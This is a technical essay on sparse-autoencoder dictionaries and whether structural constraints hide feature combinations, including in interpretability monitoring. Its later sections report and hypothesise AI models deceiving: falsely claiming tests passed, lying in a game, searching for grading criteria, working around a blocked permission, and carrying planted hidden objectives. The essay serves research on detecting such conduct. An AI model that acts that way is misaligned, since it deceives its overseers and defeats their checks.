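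A better encoder couldn't recover the strengths of the second and third features in the first example, because they partly cancel before the activation reaches the SAE, leaving only their difference of 0.2. A structure that correctly required both latents to be active wouldn't recover them either. In high-dimensional activations, most directions are closer to perpendicular than in these examples, so the losses should usually be smaller.

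Cui and colleagues also prove that an SAE exactly recovers the features when they are extremely sparse. In this limit, an activation almost never contains more than one feature, so the guarantee provides no support for using SAEs to study co-activation. Shi and colleagues mention a more positive result, that one variant of the SAE is guaranteed to recover features when activations follow a particular statistical model. They warn that such a theorem applies to a real network only if the network meets its assumptions, and that finding recognisable latents doesn't show that it does.

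### What the analogy leaves out

Checking whether a dictionary has the restricted isometry property is computationally intractable in general, which is why the theorems use random atoms. For trained dictionaries, a calculation suggests that the property often fails. If two atoms of length 1 have a cosine of $\mu$, the code with strengths 1 and −1 has a squared length of 2, but the activation it produces has a squared length of $2 - 2\mu$. The isometry constant is therefore at least $\mu$. The flat SAE on DINOv2 has a coherence of 0.728, so a single pair of atoms is enough to push its isometry constant above Friedlander and colleagues' limit of 0.5.

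Learning the atoms also changes what counts as a wrong structure, because training can rearrange, duplicate or fuse concepts to fit a rule, as in the French contract example. So the thresholds of one half and two thirds don't apply to an SAE's structure as it was before training. Measuring how often the latents obey the rule wouldn't reveal a wrong structure either, because the atoms can fit the rule when the network's concepts don't.

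Hard gates also differ from the recovery algorithms in how they handle weak parents. Baraniuk and colleagues find the best tree-shaped support with a method that averages coefficients along a branch. If a parent has a strength of 0.2 and its child a strength of 5, their average is 2.6, so the method can select the weak parent along with the strong child. A gate never turns a parent on, so it handles weak parents much worse, although it allows the same supports.

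More data can often make up for a wrong soft prior. When there are no shared variables, Negahban and Wainwright's joint method needs twice as many samples as the Lasso, but it still finds both supports. More data can't make up for a wrong hard constraint in this way. Baraniuk and colleagues show that small departures from the assumed structure do little harm. But for an arbitrary signal, even with as many measurements as a flat method needs, the error only gets close to that of the best approximation the structure allows. The squared error of 4 therefore remains for a French contract whose two latents can't be active together.

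These guarantees also cover every allowed code, however rare, whereas SAE training and explained variance depend on averages. Suppose the activations have a variance of 10 and a structure raises explained variance by one percentage point. If French contracts account for one activation in 10,000, dropping the "contract" feature from all of them would cancel less than half a percent of that gain.

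## How to tell whether a dictionary is missing a combination

Explained variance barely changes when a dictionary is missing a rare combination, so researchers have to test for that combination specifically. For example, if the French and contract latents are never active together, the texts may contain no French contracts, the network may not represent them, or the dictionary may be unable to show them. Researchers can distinguish these cases by planting combinations in artificial data, counting co-activations in a flat dictionary, training probes, and adding latents that are exempt from the structural constraint.

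### Planting combinations in artificial data

In artificial data, the researcher decides which features occur together. *SynthSAEBench* provides a standard dataset with 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, and about 34 features are present at a time. Two thirds of the features belong to trees, where a child is present only if its parent is, and siblings never occur together. The best SAEs reached an average F1 of about 0.88 at detecting the features that their latents matched. Classifiers trained on the correct labels reached 0.974 on the 4,096 most common features, so the activations contained more information than the SAEs extracted. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026), which used a different set of planted features, three of four SAE designs did much worse, recovering only 7% to 9% of the features while explaining about 71% of the variance.

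*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) uses the same artificial data to check whether common benchmark scores track how well an SAE recovers the true features. But its measures of true recovery are also averages, which can hide a missing combination. Suppose a feature is present on 1,000 activations, and 20 of these also contain a second feature. A latent that detects the first feature perfectly except on those 20 has an F1 of 0.99. A score for the combination would instead count how often both latents are active when both features are present, which here is never. (Kurochkin and colleagues' test with block-correlated features has the same limitation, because it gives one score for a whole table of similarities.)

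The choice of planted combinations matters too. In the standard *SynthSAEBench* data, every feature has at most one parent and siblings exclude each other, as in the hierarchical SAE of Muchane and colleagues. Such an SAE could do well on this data and still fail on French contracts. The software lets researchers change the features, but planting a single forbidden pair isn't enough, because training can move the two concepts to positions where the structure allows them together. The planted pairs have to exceed what any arrangement could accommodate. With one latent per feature, that takes:

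- for the run rule with $K = 2$, one feature that combines with three others;
- for a product-key grid of 128 by 128, one feature that combines with 255 others, since a latent shares a sub-key with only 254;
- for a Switch SAE, a chain of pairs that links all the features, because at least one link must cross between experts.

A second version with spare latents would show whether the dictionary gets around the constraint by duplicating concepts. The data should also include features that never occur together, to reveal false co-activations, such as those of crossing latents. A flat SAE trained on the same data is a necessary control, because flat SAEs also fail on some combinations. In *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025), an SAE clearly learned the planted features only when their co-occurrence stayed below a threshold.

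Models trained on board games let researchers check a dictionary against known facts. *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* (Karvonen, Wright and colleagues, 2024) trained SAEs on models that had learned chess and Othello from lists of moves. For chess, the researchers checked 768 facts of the form "there is a white knight on f3". The best single latent for each fact had an average F1 of 0.48. When they combined all the latents that indicated a fact with at least 95% precision, they reconstructed the board with an F1 of 0.85. Linear probes reached 0.98 on both measures. The gap between 0.48 and 0.85 suggests that many latents represent common arrangements of pieces instead of single pieces, which is a form of fusion. The paper scored single facts and whole boards, but the same data could be used to score every pair of pieces. The rules of chess also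 determine which pairs can never occur, such as two kings on adjacent squares.

### Counting co-activations in a flat dictionary

For ordinary text, researchers can train a flat dictionary, record which latents are active together, and count how many of these co-activations a proposed structure would forbid. The count depends on where each latent goes, so it should use the best assignment available. Suppose a flat dictionary has latents for French, English, contracts and recipes, and a sample contains 10 French contracts, 40 French recipes, 90 English contracts and 60 English recipes. A Switch SAE with two experts of two latents each could divide them in three ways:

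| Experts | Co-activations forbidden |
|---|---|
| French and English; contracts and recipes | 200 of 200 |
| French and contracts; English and recipes | 130 of 200 |
| French and recipes; English and contracts | 70 of 200 |

Even the best assignment loses every French contract and every English recipe. A 2 by 2 product-key grid or Kronecker head loses nothing if French and English are at opposite corners and contracts and recipes are at the other two, because each sampled combination's two features then share a row or a column. So the number of pairs a structure forbids matters less than whether the features can be placed so that those pairs never occur in the data.

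Finding the best assignment is computationally hard with thousands of latents. An approximate search still gives an upper limit on how many co-activations the best assignment forbids, because the best assignment can't forbid more than the one the search finds. Weighting each lost co-activation by the squared strength of the weaker latent gives an estimate of the added error.

At first glance, latents in flat dictionaries seem only weakly dependent on one another. Clarke, Bhatnagar and Bloom compared how often pairs of latents were active together in GPT-2 small and Gemma 2 2B with the rate expected if they were independent. Most latents were roughly independent, but a small fraction formed clusters that co-occurred more than expected. Many other pairs co-occurred less than expected, and co-occurrence fell as dictionaries grew. In *MetaSAEs*, Levinson (2026) used 35 million tokens to measure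 the phi coefficient for all 209 million pairs in a dictionary of 20,480 latents for GPT-2 large. The phi coefficient is a correlation between two on-off variables, and is 0 if they are independent. It was slightly negative for 75.7% of pairs, with a median of about −0.0005, and reached only about 0.13 for the most strongly linked pairs.

Two latents with a slightly negative correlation can still be active together often. Levinson's dictionary has 64 active latents on average, so an average latent is active on 0.31% of tokens. Two independent latents of that frequency would be active together about 340 times in 35 million tokens. At the median correlation, that falls to about 290, while a hard constraint would reduce it to zero. The count is much less informative for rare latents. If two latents are each active on one token in 100,000, the expected number of co-activations by chance is 0.0035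 in the whole sample, so finding none doesn't show that the concepts exclude each other.

Some latents combine with nearly everything. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) describes latents in a model's last layer that promote or suppress next tokens by their first letter. Of these, 21 were active on more than a tenth of all tokens, and they made up 20% of the latents active that often. A Switch SAE would have to copy latents like these into every expert.

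Co-activations can also carry meaning of their own. Clarke and colleagues found a cluster in which a latent for "some of" and a latent for "all of" were both active on phrases from "many of" to "almost all of", and their relative strengths indicated where a phrase fell in that range. Preventing the two from being active together would remove the intermediate meanings, and a structure that ties their strengths together, like a Kronecker head, could distort those meanings.

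The count also misses combinations that the flat dictionary hides. Because of absorption, the latents for "starts with S" and "short" may never be active together, so separating them would appear harmless.

### Probing for the combination

A probe is a simple classifier trained to detect something in a vector. Cao and colleagues used one to find the direction of a single latent's concept. To find where a combination disappears, a researcher can train a probe on each of the activation $x$, the reconstruction $\hat{x}$ and the residual $x - \hat{x}$. Suppose again that French recipes produce $3u$ and French contracts produce $3u + 2v$, and that the probe has to distinguish between equal numbers of each, so guessing gives 50% accuracy.

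If the dictionary drops the contract latent on French text, both kinds of text have the reconstruction $3u$, and a probe on it can only guess. The residual is $2v$ for contracts and zero for recipes, so a probe on the residual is always right. Without noise, the accuracies are:

| What happens to "contract" in French text | Activation | Reconstruction | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| The network doesn't represent it | 50% | 50% | 50% |
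| The dictionary represents it fully | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| The dictionary drops it | 100% | 50% | 100% |
| The dictionary represents it at half strength | 100% | 100% | 100% |

High accuracy on the residual alone doesn't prove a loss. If a crossing latent with atom $c$ is active at strength 3 on French contracts, the reconstruction is $3u + 2v + 3c$ and the residual is $-3c$. The residual then identifies French contracts perfectly, although the reconstruction contains both concepts in full. Fusion gives the same accuracies as a faithful code, so the researcher must also check which latents are active.

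If the structured dictionary drops the concept, comparing it with a flat dictionary that has the same training data, size and $K$ helps to find the cause. A flat dictionary with separate French and contract latents can represent a French contract even if its training data contained none. If the flat reconstruction passes and the structured one fails, the structure is the likely cause. If both fail, the cause could be the training data, the size or the encoder. The slower search for codes suggested for product keys, run with and without the rule, can then show whether the rule or the encoder caused the failure.

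Real dictionaries lose information that probes can use. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues found that probes on SAE reconstructions generalised worse to new kinds of input than probes on the original activations. They also tested probes on a few latents, but Marks points out that even a complete dictionary might not make such probes generalise better than ordinary ones. Using full vectors in all three places avoids that difficulty.

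The residual is also worth probing because it contains more than noise. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) split the error of SAEs on a Gemma model into linear and nonlinear parts. Adding either part back to the reconstruction improved the model's predictions roughly in proportion to the part's size.

### Adding latents without the rule

Probes find only the combinations that someone has thought to test. To search for others, a researcher can freeze a structured dictionary, add perhaps 64 flat latents with their own places in the code, and train them on the residual. If the contract latent's expert is never active on French text, a new latent may learn the atom $v$ and be active on French contracts. When a new latent duplicates an existing latent's atom but is active where the existing latent can't be, that is strong evidence that the rule blocked a combination. A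 new atom unlike any in the dictionary more likely means that the dictionary lacked room for the concept.

Extra latents always learn something, so the control is to add the same number of latents to a flat dictionary. *Stitching SAEs of different sizes*, a study of flat SAEs, reports that larger dictionaries learn some latents similar to those in smaller ones and some that are entirely new. Adding the new latents to a smaller SAE can improve it, but more latents are then active at once. Ordinary SAE training already does something similar, using an extra loss to train inactive latents to reconstruct what the active ones missed.

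The new latents may still go to more common features instead of rare combinations, as ordinary latents do. But if the rule blocks contracts in nine languages, each as rare as French contracts, one new latent can represent all of them and lower the average error nine times as much as a latent for French contracts alone. Training the new latents on text with extra French contracts would make the test more sensitive, but the researcher would again have to suspect that combination first.

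### A flat dictionary is not the truth

All four tests use a flat dictionary as a reference or control, and what a flat dictionary learns depends partly on chance. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2026) trained pairs of SAEs that differed only in their random starting weights. They counted a latent as shared if its encoder and decoder vectors both matched those of a single latent in the other SAE, with cosines of at least 0.7. Only 30% of latents were shared between SAEs with 131,000 latents trained on Llama 3 8B. For SAEs with 32,768 latents trained on Pythia 160M, 42% were shared, and about 35% of the latents in one SAE had no match in any of eight others. Longer training increased the overlap, while more latents or a larger $K$ reduced it.

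Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) report more encouraging results in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They trained 96 SAEs with 16,384 latents on GPT-2 and checked how often each latent's atom reappeared in the other SAEs. On average, an atom reappeared in about 75% of them, though this test was looser because it ignored the encoder vectors. About 52% of the latents reappeared in nearly every run and 10% in almost none. The unstable latents were active less often than the stable ones, and removing them had much less effect on reconstruction and on GPT-2's predictions, even when four times as many were removed.

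Counting co-activations only between stable latents would make the count more reproducible but much less complete. If 52% of latents are stable, only about 27% of pairs consist of two stable latents. Stable latents are active more often, so these pairs would account for a larger share of co-activations, roughly a third based on average frequencies.

Latents that don't reappear across training runs may still reflect something real. In artificial data, Gerasimov and colleagues placed 20 of 100 features in a single plane. Atoms for the other 80 reappeared almost every time, but atoms for those 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time, because the directions found within the plane differed from run to run. For such features, counting when the plane is active makes more sense than counting when a particular latent is.

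### Tests for atomic features

If networks have basic features that every good dictionary should find, a flat dictionary could be a better reference than its instability suggests. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) assume that activations are sums of at most $K$ of these features, which they call atomic. They prove that no other dictionary can reproduce the activations exactly with fewer active latents, and that one with fewer latents in total needs at least twice as many active ones. The theorem requires the dictionaries to satisfy the lower half of the restricted isometry condition and the data to include every combination of $K$ features in sufficiently varied strengths, so it gives no guarantee for combinations missing from the data.

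They also prove that smaller, imperfect dictionaries should recover the most common atomic features, provided that each feature sometimes occurs without each of the others. To test this, they trained flat SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents on two models that turn a whole text into one vector. About 70% of the atoms in SAEs with 4,096 latents had a match in every larger SAE. Between 26% and 59% matched across SAEs trained on different data, compared with at most 15% for principal components, the directions along which the data varies most.

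A related result for hierarchies predicts that general latents lost to splitting return in larger dictionaries. The latent for the prefix "a" was active on 96% of the "ab" cases in a dictionary with 512 latents, 24% with 2,048, and 95% with 131,072. The dip disappeared when the smaller SAEs had as many active latents as the largest. A flat dictionary can therefore lose a combination at one size or value of $K$ and show it at another, so a comparison with a structured dictionary should cover several sizes and several values of $K$.

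These results make atomic features more plausible, but they come from text-embedding models, while most SAEs operate on token activations. They are also compatible with the low overlap that Paulo and Belrose found. A larger dictionary can contain more shared latents even when a smaller percentage of its latents are shared, since 30% of 131,072 is nearly three times 42% of 32,768.

Levinson tries to make atoms more basic during training. A second, smaller SAE learns to rebuild the first SAE's atoms from 1,800 directions, and training penalizes the first SAE for atoms that are easy to rebuild. Earlier work used this kind of second-level SAE to split an "Einstein" latent into "scientist", "German" and "famous person". A second-level SAE can therefore reveal combinations that a flat dictionary has fused and that the co-activation count would miss.

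On GPT-2 large, the penalty reduced the average absolute phi coefficient by 7.5% and raised an automated interpretability score by 7.6%, but it also raised the reconstruction error by 9.3%. One latent for the word "too" split into two, one for the meaning "excessively" and one for "also". The reduction in co-occurrence may be smaller than 7.5%. The average coefficient was 0.00227 for the SAE without the penalty and about 0.00210 for the SAE with it, but four other SAEs without the penalty averaged about 0.00215. Compared with those four, the reduction is only about 2%, unless Levinson measured them differently.

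Lower co-occurrence is also a doubtful goal when looking for combinations. If a fused French-contract latent is split into "French" and "contract", two latents now activate together where one did before. This can raise average co-occurrence even though the new dictionary represents the combination more faithfully.

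## Whether constraints hide safety-relevant concepts

Safety researchers want a dictionary to show when a model is deceiving someone, handling a harmful request or treating its situation as a test. These concepts can accompany almost any topic, and they may be rare in the text that dictionaries train on. They also matter most in combinations that the text hardly contains, such as a model lying about the results of a software test. A structured dictionary could have a good deception latent that is active on novels and news, but its architecture could prevent that latent from activating when the model lies about the software results.

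### A false test report

Suppose a model reports that its program passed tests it never ran, and the activation is $3t + 2m$, where $t$ is the direction for software testing and $m$ is a perpendicular direction for deception. In the training text, deception appears on one token in 10,000, mostly in fiction and crime news, and appears together with software testing on only one in 10 million. If the dictionary fails to represent deception on the tokens where both appear, the average squared error rises by only 0.0000004. Training usually arranges a dictionary so that common combinations remain possible, but doing so for this combination would reduce the error by almost nothing. The relative position of the two latents is therefore close to random, and the probability that a structure restricts this pair is roughly the share of all pairs it restricts. The dictionaries below all have 16,384 latents.

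In a single product-key grid of 128 by 128, the probability is 98%. The scores of the two crossing latents add up to 5, as do those of testing and deception, so at least one crossing latent scores 2.5 or more, while deception scores only 2. A reader therefore sees testing and at least one unrelated latent (say, insurance claims) before deception, if deception makes the top $K$ at all. Deception may also be a crossing latent for two harmless topics that rarely appear together. A reader would then see deception in an honest text that covers both.

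In a 4 by 4 Kronecker head, only nine other latents share neither a row nor a column with the deception latent. If 2,000 latents stand for topics that deception rarely accompanies, about one of them will be among those nine, so the reader can almost certainly see testing and deception together. A risk remains that the deception latent's parents, learned from stories, respond weakly to code. If both parents are normally at 2 and code lowers one to 0.5, the latent's score falls from 2 to 1. A flat latent can also weaken on unfamiliar text, so this may not be a disadvantage specific to the heads.

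In a single-parent tree, whether a deception latent can appear alongside other concepts depends on its position. At the top level, it can combine with any of them. But the layered loss of Tree SAE favours common concepts there, so a rare concept like deception is more likely to become a child, perhaps of a crime latent. If a model gives a deceptive report during a software test, the crime latent is off, so the gate switches the deception latent off too. The reader then sees only the testing latent, as they would for an honest report. Training can't be relied on to find a better parent. Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?*, compared current SAEs on visual data and found that good hierarchies remain hard to establish.

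With eight experts and one active, there is an 87.5% chance that deception and testing are in different experts. The router then probably picks the expert for testing, the stronger concept, so the reader again sees an ordinary test report.

Groups seldom cause this problem, because latents in different groups can be active together. But if training has put both concepts in one group, a reader who looks only at the group's length sees only that the text is slightly more about testing than usual.

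### The case for structure

A flat dictionary lets latents for testing and deception activate together, but absorption still creates blind spots. If a "phishing" latent absorbs the general deception latent, a monitor that watches only the general one will miss phishing. The damage is small if the absorbing latent's label clearly suggests deception, but grows if the label sounds harmless, such as "password reset emails".

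Most structured designs tested for absorption showed less of it than flat SAEs. Smith and colleagues, who otherwise became pessimistic about SAEs, singled out Matryoshka training as encouraging for this reason. Absorption happens only when a specific case is common enough to have its own latent, so it tends to hide familiar kinds of deception, whereas a hard constraint such as a gate or router tends to hide unfamiliar ones. A structured dictionary could easily be the safer choice for a monitor that has to catch phishing every day.

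Structure can also help a dictionary learn a rare concept. A concept that appears on one token in 10 million has only 50 examples in 500 million tokens. In a 4 by 4 Kronecker head, each parent learns from four latents, so it may get about four times as many examples. This helps if the four concepts have something in common. Otherwise, the parent has to respond to a mixture of them. As in compressed sensing, the benefit depends on how well the structure fits the data.

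Finally, the computation that structural constraints save can be used for more latents. A deception latent that can't activate in seven eighths of contexts is still more useful than none. For a laboratory with a fixed budget, the fair comparison is often between a large structured dictionary and a small flat one that lacks the concept.

### Rare concepts and dictionary size

In a simple model, a dictionary's size determines how rare a concept it can include. Suppose the $r$-th most common concept appears on one token in $r$, all concepts are equally strong, and training gives one latent to each concept in order of frequency. A dictionary with 65,536 latents then includes concepts as rare as one token in 65,536. Deception, at one token in 10,000, has a latent. A concept that appears on one token in a million, as awareness of being tested might, requires a dictionary with a million latents.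 The actual number is probably higher, because feature splitting uses up latents on common concepts.

Expert routing changes this calculation for concepts that cut across topics. If deception were spread evenly over eight experts, each expert would need its own copy of the concept, and each copy would be used on only one token in 80,000, which is below the cutoff for 65,536 latents. A concept that belongs to a single topic needs only one copy, so routing doesn't put it at a disadvantage. But for the same computation, eight experts can have eight times as many latents in total. This lowers the cutoff to one token in 524,288, so all eight copies are common enough to be included.

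The extra latents don't help when a concept is spread unevenly across experts. If deception appears mostly in fiction and in only one in 10 million of the code expert's tokens, that expert won't learn a latent for it. A flat dictionary doesn't need a separate latent for deception in code, because the latent it learned from fiction can also activate on code.

There is little published evidence on the effect of dictionary size. He et al. compared dictionaries of about 16,000 and 65,000 latents for Qwen3-1.7B, with the same average number of latents active. On attention outputs, the larger dictionary preserved the model's performance less consistently across layers. They suggest that more splitting and absorption may explain this. They didn't look at rare concepts, but if they are right, a larger flat dictionary could gain a latent for a rare concept while developing more gaps in its general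 latents.

### The closest thing to a direct test

No published experiment seems to test whether product keys, Kronecker heads, gated trees or expert routing hide a safety-relevant concept. *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (Wu and Che, 2026) comes closest. Wu and Che trained one dictionary of 65,536 latents on four language models at once and kept its code fixed. For a fifth model, they fitted only a new decoder, then trained a second dictionary on what the first failed to reconstruct. This resembles adding unrestricted latents to a frozen dictionary to find what it misses.

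Wu and Che planted hidden objectives in Mistral and Qwen models by training a small set of added weights. The objectives were to promote a fictional dessert brand, to defend Ptolemy's epicycles, and to advocate the Flying Spaghetti Monster. In all six runs, the second dictionary's top-ranked latent matched the planted objective, and intervening on that latent reduced the planted behaviour to zero. For Mistral, they also trained an ordinary SAE and a crosscoder that compares two models, and neither ranked the planted objective first.

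The experiment supports organising a dictionary so that new material is separate from familiar material. It doesn't test the concern about forbidden combinations, because latents from the two dictionaries can freely be active together. The planted objectives were also conspicuous topics that the other four models were unlikely to promote. Deception would be harder to isolate because every model already represents it, so a shared dictionary may well absorb it into its ordinary latents. A latent that ranks lower in an ordinary SAE may also still be present there.

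### What flat dictionaries miss anyway

Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether SAEs help to detect harmful intent in prompts to Gemma 2 9B. They trained probes on a mix of harmful requests, harmless requests and several jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safety training. The hardest test used prompts from other sources and jailbreaks that were not in the training set. It also included prompts that looked harmful but had a harmless purpose, such as asking for synonyms of the words in a dangerous request.

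A linear probe on the full activations was almost perfect even on new kinds of prompt, with a 99.9% chance of scoring a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one. The best single SAE latent couldn't fit even the training set. About 20 latents together could fit it, but they did clearly worse than the linear probe on the new kinds of prompt. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed about half of that gap.

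The results for probes on the SAE's reconstruction are more relevant to forbidden combinations. These probes performed worse than probes on the activations, by 0.002 on new prompts of familiar kinds and by 0.048 on unfamiliar kinds, where a harmful request came with an unfamiliar source or disguise. This fits the worry about unusual combinations, but the dictionaries were flat and had no forbidden pairs. A structured dictionary would have to lose more than this before its structure could be blamed.

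In *The Secret Agenda*, DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues (2025) found something similar with lies. They placed 38 language models in a social deduction game where lying about their role was the easiest way to win, and every model lied at least once. Latents with automatic labels such as "deception and betrayal" mostly stayed off during the lies, although one for secrecy reliably activated. Turning deception latents up or down in Llama 3.3 70B didn't stop the lying, although the same method stopped the model from mentioning bananas.

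These results are preliminary, with as few as two trials for some models, but they are a useful warning for anyone testing a structured dictionary. If a Switch SAE's deception latents had failed to activate during these lies, the router would have seemed the obvious cause. There was no router here, so the failure must have another explanation. The labels may be wrong, the secrecy latent may have absorbed deception, or the models may not represent a lie in a game the way they represent betrayal in a story.

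In a second experiment, DeLeeuw and colleagues used prompts about insider trading and looked at all the latents together, ignoring their labels. The overall pattern separated responses that made the illegal trade from refusals. But the most informative latents included one for code that executes trades and one for quantity fields in data, so the separation may reflect the content of the texts more than any dishonesty.

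*Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) compared SAE latents with full activations as inputs for lie detectors, using one layer of Gemma 2 27B. The latents did slightly worse or about equally well on most datasets. But they improved some detectors when the model was under pressure to cause harm, apparently by separating deception from other safety-related signals. That benefit depends on deception and the other signals having separate latents that can be active at the same time, which a hard constraint may prevent.

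### Refusal has more than one direction

Researchers have studied the internal structure of refusal more closely than that of any other safety-relevant behaviour, so it gives some idea of which constraints might fit. Early work found that a single direction controls whether a model refuses a request. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) instead found, in every model tested, cones of up to five dimensions in which any direction strengthens refusal. Hindupur and colleagues also cite refusal and role-playing as safety-relevant features with several axes.

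Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, calculated a direction for each of 11 sets of prompts, including hate speech, requests beyond the model's abilities and questions with missing information. On Gemma 2 9B, the cosines between these directions were typically 0.4 to 0.6, and some pairs were almost perpendicular. Removing the safety direction mostly stopped safety refusals, but the model still refused about 30% to 50% of prompts in the categories unrelated to safety. Yet adding any of the directions had nearly the same effect on how often the model refused. The directions differed in how they made the model refuse, such as by citing a policy or asking for clarification.

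Joad and colleagues used flat SAEs and found a core of latents shared by many kinds of refusal, plus others specific to a style or subject. A tree could represent this well if the core is the parent and its children occur only in refusals. The five-dimensional cone would fit into one group of six latents. One-expert routing looks like a poor match, because the core has to combine with every subject the model refuses to discuss, so each expert would need a copy of it. If a structure hides only the specialised latents, a reader would still see that the model refused but might misjudge why or how.

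Copies would also affect the search for refusal latents. He et al. examined a single refused request about hacking and found latents that steer Qwen3 models towards refusal. That search can find the shared core in a flat dictionary, but in a Switch SAE it would find only latents from the experts the router selected for that request, and suppressing them might leave refusals on other subjects unchanged.

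### Audits and safety assessments

In *AuditBench*, an AI agent used different tools to investigate 56 models with planted behaviours, such as secret political loyalties. With ordinary conversation alone, the agent identified the behaviour in 35.5% of attempts. The best tool, which used another model to generate varied openings for the target model to continue, raised this to 58.0%. The SAE tool gave little benefit on any type of model.

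*AuditBench* reports that agents often failed to use good evidence from their tools or to distinguish it from noise. It doesn't single out missing latents as a cause. However, one step in the SAE tool could hide unusual combinations of latents even with a perfect dictionary. The tool takes the 50 strongest latents at each token, has a language model judge whether they share a theme, and discards tokens where they don't. If a deception latent appeared among latents for software testing, the tool might discard that token as noise. A product-key dictionary would make this worse, since its crossing latents add unrelated entries to the list.

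AI companies have used SAEs to assess their own models. Anthropic listed SAE features among its tools for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. In April, its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview described monitoring on a larger scale. Anthropic selected latents for concepts including deception, reward hacking and evaluation awareness, and recorded each latent's highest activation on samples of training transcripts. It flagged a transcript if that value was in the top 1% of a reference set. Claude then sorted the flagged transcripts, and people read the most worrying ones.

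Some of the findings resembled the false test report. In one, a latent for "strategic manipulation" was active while the model searched a file system for its task's grading criteria. In another, latents for secrecy and evasion were active while the model wrote a code comment that described a workaround for a blocked permission but didn't mention concealment. These cases show that latents for such concepts can be active on purely technical text, and that seeing them there is useful. Anthropic's account of its methods gives the SAE's layer but not its architecture, so we can't tell from these cases how a structured dictionary would have performed.

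A Switch SAE might have missed them if the router sent the technical text to an expert without the relevant latent. Taking the highest activation over a whole transcript reduces this risk, because the latent needs to activate only once. If the router chose an expert with the latent for one token in 100, independently each time, it would have a 99.3% chance of doing so at least once in 500 tokens. In practice, routing follows the topic, so the router could still never choose that expert in a long transcript about code.

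By September 2026, Anthropic was using a different method for this kind of analysis. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 relies on natural language autoencoders, which turn an activation into a written explanation. One of its examples is nearly identical to the false test report. An early version of the model claimed that a game strategy had won in its test runs, but the explanations indicated that the model had never run them. A written explanation has no list of allowed supports, so it can mention any combination. But it can be wrong in ways that are hard to trace, and Anthropic warned in April that a similar method sometimes invents details.

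### Finding unknown concepts and detecting known ones

The damage from a hard constraint depends on the task. Peng and colleagues recommend SAEs for discovering unknown concepts rather than detecting known ones. Researchers can detect a known concept, such as harmful intent, with a linear probe, which uses the full activation and is therefore unaffected by constraints on a dictionary. If a laboratory has a good probe for deception, a hard constraint that suppresses the deception latent on technical text does little damage to the laboratory's monitoring.

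Smith and colleagues' own work includes a small example of discovery. One of the latents that best separated harmful from harmless prompts responded to question marks. It separated the two sets because only the harmless one contained questions. The researchers had not thought to look for this difference and corrected the data before training the probes.

Peng and colleagues add that unreliable latents are less harmful in discovery. A researcher can label the data directly to test a hypothesis that a latent suggests. If a product-key dictionary shows "insurance claims" next to "software testing", someone can read the text and dismiss the false entry. But a missing entry gives the researcher nothing to check. For discovery, a structure that adds unrelated latents is therefore safer than a gate or router that removes relevant ones, provided the unrelated latents don't push the relevant ones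 out of the top $K$.

How much a missing combination matters also depends on where the unknown behaviour occurs. If a model deceives people in many situations, a latent that detects the deception in only some of them is enough to raise suspicion. If it deceives only when reporting software tests, a dictionary that forbids combining deception with test reporting could hide the whole behaviour. A probe may not help either, because it needs examples of a behaviour that nobody knows about.

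Marks argues for a use between these two, and attributes only about 35% of interpretability's expected value to finding problems that nobody anticipated. More of the value, in this view, comes from telling apart two known mechanisms when no data separates them. For example, a model might give the answer it considers correct or the one it expects the human to consider correct. If these answers always match in the available examples, a probe can't learn the difference. A dictionary trained on broader text might have a latent for each mechanism, and a researcher could check which is active. But that check works only if the dictionary allows each latent to be active alone and both to be active together. If the latents are in different experts of a Switch SAE, the researcher will never see both active at once, even when the network is using both mechanisms.
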